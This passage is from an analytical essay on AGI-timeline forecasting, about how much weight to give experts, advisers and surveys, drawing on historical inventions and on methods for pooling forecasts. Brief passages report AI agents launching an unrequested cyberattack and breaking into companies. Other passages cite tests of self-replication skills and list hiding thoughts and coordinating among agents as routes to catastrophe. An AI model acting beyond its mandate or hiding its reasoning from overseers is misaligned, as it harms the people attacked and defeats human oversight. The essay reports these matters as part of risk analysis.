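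The council's list of warning signs has held up better than its forecast. Researchers had suggested watching for a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. Within about seven years, ordinary chatbots could do all of these. Another suggested sign, a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning, still hasn't appeared. The council also warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow.

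### JASON and the wrong part of the field

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. In 2016 the Defense Department asked it whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI). JASON answered "generally speaking, no" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Deep learning had set off a revolution in AI, but JASON saw no sign of one in AGI and advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest".

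JASON heard from nine academics, seven government officials and one person from a company, Peter Norvig of Google. Yet it found that a growing share of the leading research required huge datasets and many chips, which only large organisations had. By its own account, then, it had heard very little from the kind of organisation that was increasingly leading the field.

JASON's conclusion was close to what prominent academics were saying. Its report quoted a Stanford panel that thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. JASON also said that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", and it treated AGI as a small, separate research area. The next major advance came from outside that area. Five months after the report, Google researchers published the transformer, a deep learning design built on a technique called attention, and the most general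 AI systems so far have come from it. JASON had listed attention networks in a section on possible technological surprises.

The same document shows how detail disappears in a summary. JASON's executive summary describes self-driving vehicles as practical and held back less by technology than by policy. Fifty pages later, JASON says their performance is only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions and expects military versions to take at least a decade of hard work. An official who read only the summary would have been far too optimistic about self-driving vehicles.

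### Two messages from one White House

In August 2025, just after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, two White House advisers said the argument about imminent AGI was over. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "doomers" had expected one model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that the leading models were bunched together. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it had effectively been proved wrong.

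Most researchers also thought AGI wasn't imminent, but few would have said that anyone had proved it. Sacks's evidence counts against a single company getting far ahead of the others. It doesn't show how fast AI is advancing overall, because competing companies can all speed up together. Krishnan's conclusion rested heavily on recent releases, and a year later AI had solved a Millennium problem. Both men had been technology investors, and they worked for a president who wanted light regulation, which is easier to defend if superhuman AI is far away.

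Thirteen months later the same White House adopted the term "Super Intelligence", which seemed to reverse its position but is just its new name for all AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order entitled "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence", and he and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord would have had much the same title whether or not officials expected AI to surpass the best human experts, so the title is almost no evidence of what they believe about feasibility (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

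The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. They also promised to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop their models from hacking into systems. AI agents had broken into several companies in the months before, so officials could want all of this without expecting superhuman AI. The promises are voluntary, and there are no penalties for breaking them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

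The White House also gave a reason for the new name, saying in a statement that today's systems do far more than imitate or automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This claim is about current AI, so someone who thinks superhuman AI is fifty years away could accept it.

### Advisers who run their own tests

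The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the false consensus of 2016. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They wrote that some experts thought AI could advance slowly over the coming months and years, others rapidly, and others extremely rapidly. This describes the field fairly, but a minister still has to choose among the three views.

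It was also out of date when it appeared. Writing ended in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced its much stronger o3 model, so Bengio had to add a note. The team has since published shorter updates between the annual editions.

Britain's AI Security Institute can move faster because it tests models itself, sometimes before their release. In December 2025 it published trends from its tests of more than 30 models. The average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

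A government with results like these doesn't have to wait for academics to notice a change and a committee to describe it. Its testers may now know more than most university researchers about what the newest models can do, though they probably still know less than the companies, which decide what to hand over and when. The tests also concentrate on dangerous skills, so they are only indirect evidence of whether AI will outperform the best experts at nearly everything. To estimate when that will happen, testers have to extrapolate like everyone else.

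Government technology advisers have mostly matched or lagged behind the researchers they consulted. Lighthill agreed with the majority view of his day. The American advisers of 2016 and 2017 leaned towards the cautious side of the field, and Sacks and Krishnan claimed more than the evidence supported. Advisers have occasionally been ahead, as when British scientists told their government in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, but those scientists had done the calculations themselves.

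A forecaster who has already counted researchers' opinions should give almost no extra weight to an adviser who repeats them. New test results deserve more weight, and so does an adviser who has seen unreleased models and reaches a conclusion the government doesn't want to hear.

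## Whether agreement comes before an invention or after it

Experts who reach the right answer only after a machine is running are no help to a forecaster. Experts agreed years before some inventions and years after others, and the technical details explain much of the difference.

### Powered flight

In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American scientists of his day, argued that a practical flying machine would need a new metal or a new force of nature. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. Each square foot of wing then has to hold up twice the weight, so a small model that flies proves little about a machine big enough to carry a person.

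The geometry was right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. The doubled machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster, and petrol engines were quickly becoming light enough to make that possible. Newcomb published more doubts in October 1903, and Wilbur and Orville Wright flew on 17 December that year.

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Their glider had just produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and their next glider flew well.

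From then on the Wrights had good reason to expect success, but hardly anyone else had seen the evidence. *Scientific American* still doubted their reports in January 1906. Most European experts accepted their claims only when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908, more than four and a half years after the first flight.

### From "moonshine" to the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than the rare hits released.

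The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would spread without anyone having to keep firing particles. But Szilard didn't know which element might do this, and he spent years on the wrong ones. Rutherford was right that the existing method would never work, but he shouldn't have dismissed every other method.

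Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were experimenting on uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that its nuclei were splitting, as Reed recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). Enrico Fermi was still 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, according to Yudkowsky, but three years later he ran the first one.

A bomb looked even harder to build. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water would help the reaction, but the reaction would then be so slow that the bomb would blow itself apart after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives. In early 1940, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* examined what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

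Neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump before they can split anything. In a large enough lump, more are born than escape, and the reaction explodes. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, where

average distance = 1 / (nuclei per cubic centimetre × target area of each nucleus).

They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a target area of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. That gave an average distance of 2.6 centimetres, a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of 600 grams.

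The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate whether an atomic bomb could be built. The committee wrote that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941).

| | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | MAUD Committee, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 600 g critical mass | about 11 kg in a bomb | about 46 kg critical mass |
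| Explosive force | 1,000 tons of dynamite | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons of TNT at Hiroshima |
| Date | none given | material ready by the end of 1943 | bomb used in August 1945 |

The first estimate of the critical mass was about 77 times too low. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius about four times too small accounts for most of the error. Reed traces it to an overestimate of the target area.

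The error hardly affected the conclusion that a bomb was possible, because an aircraft could carry a bomb built around 46 kilograms of uranium almost as easily as one built around 600 grams. The error mattered much more for timing. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant that would separate 100 grams a day, which would take six days to produce 600 grams but about fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms.

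The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test the bomb's main principle on a small scale, because nothing much happens below the critical mass. But physicists could measure the inputs to the calculation with tiny samples. Two independent measurements had already put the number of neutrons released per fission at about 2.3. A sceptic who accepted the measurements and the theory could dispute little except the engineering.

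Agreement still spread slowly. The physicist Marcus Oliphant recalled that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, had put the British reports in a safe without showing them to its members (quoted in Ptak 2008). The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says that a draft of the British report, which reached Vannevar Bush in July 1941, helped the American effort "turn the corner". That November, a National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) warned that fission weapons might dominate warfare within a few years.

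All of this was secret. German physicists interned by the British didn't at first believe the news from Hiroshima, although they had worked on uranium throughout the war. The experts with the right information had reached agreement roughly four years before the bomb existed, but an outside forecaster in 1942 couldn't have known this.

### Does AI have a critical mass?

AI companies can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power to train it. On their curve, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI later said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

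This resembles what Frisch and Peierls did, except that nobody knows how low the loss has to be for superhuman AI. Suppose two experts accept the same curve, but one thinks superhuman AI needs a loss 20% lower than today's and the other thinks 50%. The first expects this to take about 87 times today's computing power, and the second about a million times. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year, their predicted dates will be almost seven years apart, even though they agree on every measurement. An expert who thinks predicting text is the wrong skill to measure could reject both dates.

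Self-improving AI is mathematically closer to the atomic bomb. A chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission, and the same kind of threshold applies to the runaway self-improvement that Ramez Naam doubts and Daniel Kokotajlo expects. Physicists could count neutrons in a laboratory, but no experiment has yet given a number for AI research that both men accept.

### Forecasts that came too early

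Experts can be wrong even when they know the target, as happened with fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion in hot gas. A few months later his team found that the neutrons taken as evidence of this had a different origin.

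By then the engineer John Lawson had calculated how hot and dense the gas must be, and how long it must stay that way, to give out more energy than it takes in. Nobody could calculate whether a given machine would reach those conditions, because hot gas kept leaking out of magnetic fields in ways theorists hadn't foreseen. In December 2022 an American laser experiment produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and nobody yet sells electricity from fusion.

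Funding partly excuses the failed fusion forecasts. Some assumed a large budget, and a 1976 US government plan showed that at the lowest level of funding there might never be a working reactor. Still, fusion scientists couldn't predict their progress even though they knew their target. AI researchers, by contrast, can predict some kinds of progress but don't know how much progress superhuman AI requires.

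Experts on molecular manufacturing couldn't agree on what the machine would look like. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Some enthusiasts later expected them within a few decades. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that they would never work. He said that a machine would need many "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, that there would be no room for them, and that the atoms would stick to them.

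Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecular machinery in living cells builds complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel. Their exchange, published in 2003, did not settle the dispute, and three years later a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such machines might eventually work. The committee recommended experiments.

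Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the enthusiasts were wrong about timing. Smalley may have been right that it is impossible, but years of failure are weak evidence of that, especially when few people are trying. Most researchers moved on to other kinds of nanotechnology, and outsiders can mistake a field's loss of interest in an idea for a refutation of it.

### Why lists of wrong sceptics mislead

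Newcomb and Rutherford appear in many arguments for ignoring sceptical experts. These arguments leave out the sceptics who were right, because people rarely repeat stories about scientists who doubted an invention that never arrived. The stories can also be exaggerated. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right. One was Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. He had learned the idea from his professor at Yale, and *Scientific American* was writing about a "dinosaur renaissance" within seven years of his first paper.

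A fair count would start with a list of proposed inventions drawn up before anyone knew what became of them, such as everything one magazine discussed in 1950. It would keep the proposals since forgotten and record what experts said about each one, including any dates and probabilities they gave. Predictions whose deadlines haven't passed would count as unresolved.

Here is an invented result for 120 proposals.

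| | Arrived within 20 years | Didn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doubted it | 10 | 90 |
| Experts expected it | 8 | 12 |

The sceptics were right 90% of the time, though the ten who were wrong would be enough to fill a chapter. They were right so often mostly because few proposed inventions arrive at all. Experts doubted 88% of the inventions that didn't arrive and 56% of those that did, so their doubt lowers the chance of arrival only from 15% to 10% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of non-arrival).

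Yudkowsky similarly points out that people were also saying flight was decades away when it really was. Experts who don't see how to build something tend to say "fifty years" whether the wait turns out to be fifty years or two, so their estimate doesn't help much to predict which it will be. This is a better argument than the list of wrong sceptics, but it too needs a fair count of how often it holds. The AI Impacts milestones are closer to a fair count, because the surveyors wrote down the questions before they knew the answers.

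### Finding consensus in citations

To find out when a field has agreed, a forecaster could look at its papers instead of asking its members. Shwed and Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) does this with citation networks. As The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* explains, the method assumes that researchers mostly cite papers they agree with. Rival camps show up as clumps in the network, and the clumps fade as the field comes to agree.

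Modularity, a common measure of such clumps, is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share that would do so by chance. With two equal camps, 50% of citations would stay inside by chance, so if 90% do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If citations are made without regard to camp, it is zero.

*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's later reply to critics, describes different paths that a field can take. Climate research followed a "spiral", in which each answer quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s was "cyclical" and stayed stuck on old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because the critics were outsiders whose objections had little to do with the science. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark had objected that Shwed and Bearman's method doesn't separate approving citations from hostile ones, a serious problem in a field where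 opponents cite each other to disagree.

Agreement on smoking and climate change took a long time. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General officially accepted the link in 1964. According to a project summary on Grantome, the method also found strong disagreement during the 1970s, which interviews traced to scientists working on a safer cigarette. Agreement on climate change took about thirty years.

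Experts would agree in 2036 if agreement took fourteen years from ChatGPT's release in 2022, and in 2052 if it took thirty. The latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence, 2042, falls between the two. The starting date is arbitrary, and a question about the future may take longer to settle than one about the causes of cancer. Citation networks also omit anything AI companies don't publish.

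### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" against people who planned to start worrying about AI once it was clearly close. He argued that no such moment would come. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

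Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hesitate to react to signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would make it acceptable in the same way to act on concerns about AI. Experts could always dispute the significance of an advance by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than people thought.

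He also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers: emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to.

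A reader who commented on the essay was more charitable to the experts. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. An invention that depends on a single insight may be similar, in which case experts could keep saying "about twenty years" until the invention arrives without making a mistake.

Grace (2021) objected that even real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually escape danger through a gradual build-up of evidence and discussion, helped by a few who risk embarrassment by speaking early. She thinks fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

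By 2026 there had been many candidates for an alarm. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* described Microsoft's chatbot as one. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was close, but had never widely agreed on any of them, and that AI passed them without convincing the world. AI's success with the Millennium problems didn't bring agreement either, since it changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind but not Ege Erdil's.

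Companies have tried to set their own warning thresholds, with little success. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had defined the point at which a model would warrant caution, then moved it as competition increased.

Yudkowsky was less accurate in predicting what powerful people would say. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing fears of catastrophe almost until the end. But in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that building AI too fast was "reckless" and that companies should "pace the frontier". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him, according to Shapshak's *AI safety warnings finally heard* (2026). Shapshak attributes this partly to the disclosure that 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together on a cyberattack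 nobody had asked for.

Worrying without being sure had also become respectable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. That fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's.

But these people had come to agree that AI was dangerous enough to need more care, which is different from agreeing on when superhuman AI will arrive. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that even its five experts disagree about the odds. Yudkowsky has so far been right about the narrower claim that no event would make it common knowledge that AGI is near. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the change of mood in September came only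 about a year before that.

### Questions that may stay open until the end

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit working to make superintelligent AI safe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects several basic disputes that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

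He thinks some parts of the question are clear enough. According to *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), he lists four skills an AI would need in order to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He says companies already train for very similar abilities.

The news site Glavred quotes Irving as saying that he used to give a range of 10% to 90%, and eventually took the middle of it as the honest answer. He doesn't expect his estimate to leave that range before the outcome is known. Moving from 50% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, so he is in effect predicting that the combined evidence before then will favour either side by less than that. Three independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the same side with a ratio of 2, would nearly reach that limit. This is a bold prediction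 about a field that changes so quickly, and a forecaster with a firmer view of how AI systems learn might reasonably reject it.

His reason for it is more persuasive than the number. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he describes a "phase shift" he expects as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors, so tests on today's systems may not show how later ones will behave. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would leave little time to find better tests.

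His essay is about danger, and experts may well settle the question of feasibility sooner. Anyone can see whether AI has started to do a job it couldn't do before, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it is more capable. The MAUD Committee couldn't test its main principle on a small scale either, but physicists knew which quantities would determine the answer and could measure them in a laboratory. Nobody has yet identified such quantities for an AI that is smarter than the people testing it.

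## How much weight to give current expert opinion

Nobody can yet measure how close AI is to outperforming the best human experts, so forecasters have to rely partly on the opinions of experts on AI. Those opinions deserve weight only to the extent that the experts would say something different if the truth were different.

The latest LEAP survey, for example, implies that experts see about a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2039. How far a forecaster who started at 60% should move depends on how likely experts would be to give such a low figure if AGI is coming by 2039, and how likely if it isn't. Experts have expected many AI milestones later than they arrived, so they might well give a figure this low half of the time even if AGI is coming by 2039, and 75% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 against AGI by 2039, and the forecaster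 should drop to 50%. If experts were better at anticipating AGI, and would give such a low figure only 15% of the time when it was coming but still 75% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio would be 5 and the forecaster should drop to 23%.

### Four positions on deference

The simplest policy is to adopt the median expert's forecast. An outsider who disagrees with hundreds of specialists has probably missed something the specialists know. The median forecast in the 2022 persuasion tournament was clearly more accurate than a typical participant's. Using the median also stops people from picking whichever expert already agrees with them.

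A median cancels only the errors that experts don't share, so a survey of 1,580 people may be only as informative as about ten independent opinions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. AI did so in September 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd's review for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being any good at judging trends across the field. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by 2025, though it arguably already could.

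Others prefer to follow forecasters with measured track records, because a good record is hard to fake. AI systems now have records too. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that a July analysis found AI systems performed as well as superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions.

Those records don't seem to carry over to questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Forecasters usually do best by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly. For AI, that may work less well than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling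 laws.

Forecasters with good records don't agree on a date either. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of them that used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. In 2023, a team called Samotsvety, which had studied AI much more closely, gave it the same chance of arriving by about 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain some of the 18-year gap.

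80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group it reviews but finds none of them especially reliable. It prefers to work out a date from what drives AI progress and use expert opinion as a check. This helps because a forecaster with a model knows which assumption to change when a prediction fails. Todd's forecasts give this approach some support. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% a year early. But he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

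Careful people who build models can get very different dates, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have, which makes it harder to trust any one model. A forecaster whose model contradicts most experts should be able to explain what the experts are getting wrong. The forecaster could plausibly say that they haven't thought much about timing, but that is a poor explanation if the disagreement is about the technical limits of current systems.

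Planners could also give surveys almost no weight. Sarma and colleagues come close to this when they advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for early AGI in the same way. This is good advice about preparation, but planners with a limited budget still have to decide how much to spend on each scenario based on how likely they think it is. If they ignore the surveys, they will have to use their own guesses.

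Building a model and checking it against the experts seems the best of the four options for someone willing to do the work. Someone with only a hunch should stay much closer to the experts. Both are choosing how much weight to give expert opinion, from 0 (ignore the experts) to 1 (adopt their forecast).

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the two most common ways of combining forecasts. One is to average the probabilities. The other is to average their log-odds, where

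log-odds = ln(probability / (1 − probability)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because a given likelihood ratio always shifts them by the same amount.

Averaging experts' probabilities and averaging their log-odds give similar answers for mid-range probabilities but different ones near 0% or 100%. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the first method gives 5.5% and the second gives 3.2%.

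Neyman illustrates the case for averaging log-odds with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees anything. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only about 50%. Averaging their log-odds, then rescaling so that the three chances add up to 100%, gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible.

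*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging experts' probabilities directly. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds for one outcome at a time gives each outcome about 32.5%, and the total is about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others. A forecaster who divides the future into "AGI by 2035", "AGI from 2036 to 2060" and "later or never" would have the same problem.

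Averaging probabilities is also exactly right when one expert has the correct answer, the others add no information, and nobody can tell who that expert is. But the average can be badly misleading if one person's estimate is absurd. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put a lottery ticket's chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying.

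Averaging probabilities makes sense for AI forecasts when forecasters hold rival theories and only one can be right, as with whether AI will set off a runaway loop of self-improvement. Averaging log-odds is better when each forecaster has seen different evidence and has a good reason for any extreme probability.

### When to push the average further

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the forecasts. Neyman uses the example of a coin of unknown bias, much like Aumann's. Two experts each see one toss land heads and raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different tosses, but either kind of average gives 2/3 in both cases.

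Forecasters correct for this by "extremizing", or pushing the average further from the prior. Neyman reports that doubling the average move away from the prior, measured in log-odds, has worked well on real forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm.

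This method is hard to use for AGI because nobody agrees on the prior. Suppose several experts each give AGI by 2039 a 20% chance. If they started from 50%, their evidence counted against it, and doubling the move in log odds gives 6%. If they started from 10%, their evidence counted in favour, and doubling the move gives 36%.

Extremizing also helps most when people have different information, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. A forecaster should therefore not extremize survey averages. Extremizing makes more sense when two people with unrelated evidence, such as a chip analyst and someone who has tested unreleased models, have both revised their estimates in the same direction from a similar starting point.

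### A worked example: AGI by 2039

The experts' 20% is a rough figure, calculated by multiplying two medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported: an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it does arrive before 2100.

A forecaster whose own estimate is 60% can combine the two figures with

pooled log-odds = (1 − *w*) × own log-odds + *w* × experts' log-odds,

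where *w* is the weight on the experts. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405 and those of 20% are −1.386. With a weight of 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.405 − 0.3 × 1.386, or −0.132, which is a probability of 47%.

| Weight on experts | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities | Implied likelihood ratio against 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 47% | 48% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 2.4 |
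| 0.7 | 30% | 32% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6 |

The choice of method changes the answer by at most two points here, while raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 changes it by 16 or 17. The last column can be used to check whether a weight is reasonable. Using a weight of 0.7 means assuming the experts' forecast would be 3.5 times as likely in a world where AGI is not coming by 2039 as in one where it is. Someone who thinks the true ratio is only 1.5 should use a weight of about 0.2.

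All of this assumes the forecaster arrived at 60% before looking at the survey. If the forecaster had already lowered the estimate from 70% because of the survey, pooling it with the survey would count the experts twice.

### Correcting for past underestimates

If experts have consistently predicted that AI advances would come later than they did, a forecaster can move the experts' forecast earlier before pooling it with others, much as someone can add ten minutes to a clock that is always ten minutes slow. Giving the experts less weight is a different response, suited to errors that are random.

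How much to add depends on who made the forecast and what it was about. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

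Even if forecasters' misses have all been in the same direction, they may not continue. Astral Codex Ten describes two interpretations. Forecasters may have a lasting blind spot about AI, or AI abilities may rise together, in which case the misses since 2022 amount to one big surprise and we should expect progress to return to a more normal pace.

Suppose experts forecast a 20% probability, and a lasting blind spot would justify doubling their odds, which raises the probability to 33%. If they were surprised only once, the forecast stays at 20%. A forecaster who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should average these probabilities, since only one explanation is right, and use about 27%.

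| Figure used for the experts | Pooled with weight 0.3 | Pooled with weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no correction) | 47% | 30% |
| 27% (blind spot half likely) | 50% | 36% |
| 33% (odds doubled) | 52% | 41% |
| 50% (odds doubled twice) | 57% | 53% |

The last row shows the danger of correcting twice. Even with a weight of 0.7, the experts would barely change the forecaster's original 60%.

This is easy to do by accident, because the experts may already have corrected themselves. LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. Todd had underestimated progress partly because he didn't know whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone who now adjusts his forecasts for his early misses would probably overshoot.

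The forecaster's own 60% may also have risen because experts have so often been too slow. If so, doubling the experts' odds for the same reason would count those misses twice. Someone who doubles the odds and also gives experts less weight because they have been too slow counts the misses twice as well.

LEAP's experts gave their forecasts before AI solved its first Millennium problem, so it is reasonable to raise them in response. But the same proof shouldn't also count as another example of experts underestimating the pace of AI progress.

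### When a panel decides the answer

LEAP also settles questions besides the AGI one by a later vote of its own panel. These votes let the institute reward accuracy on subjects that nobody can measure directly, such as whether AI progress has been rapid.

In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at that point as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

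*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal raised the objection with the institute, which accepted it and corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

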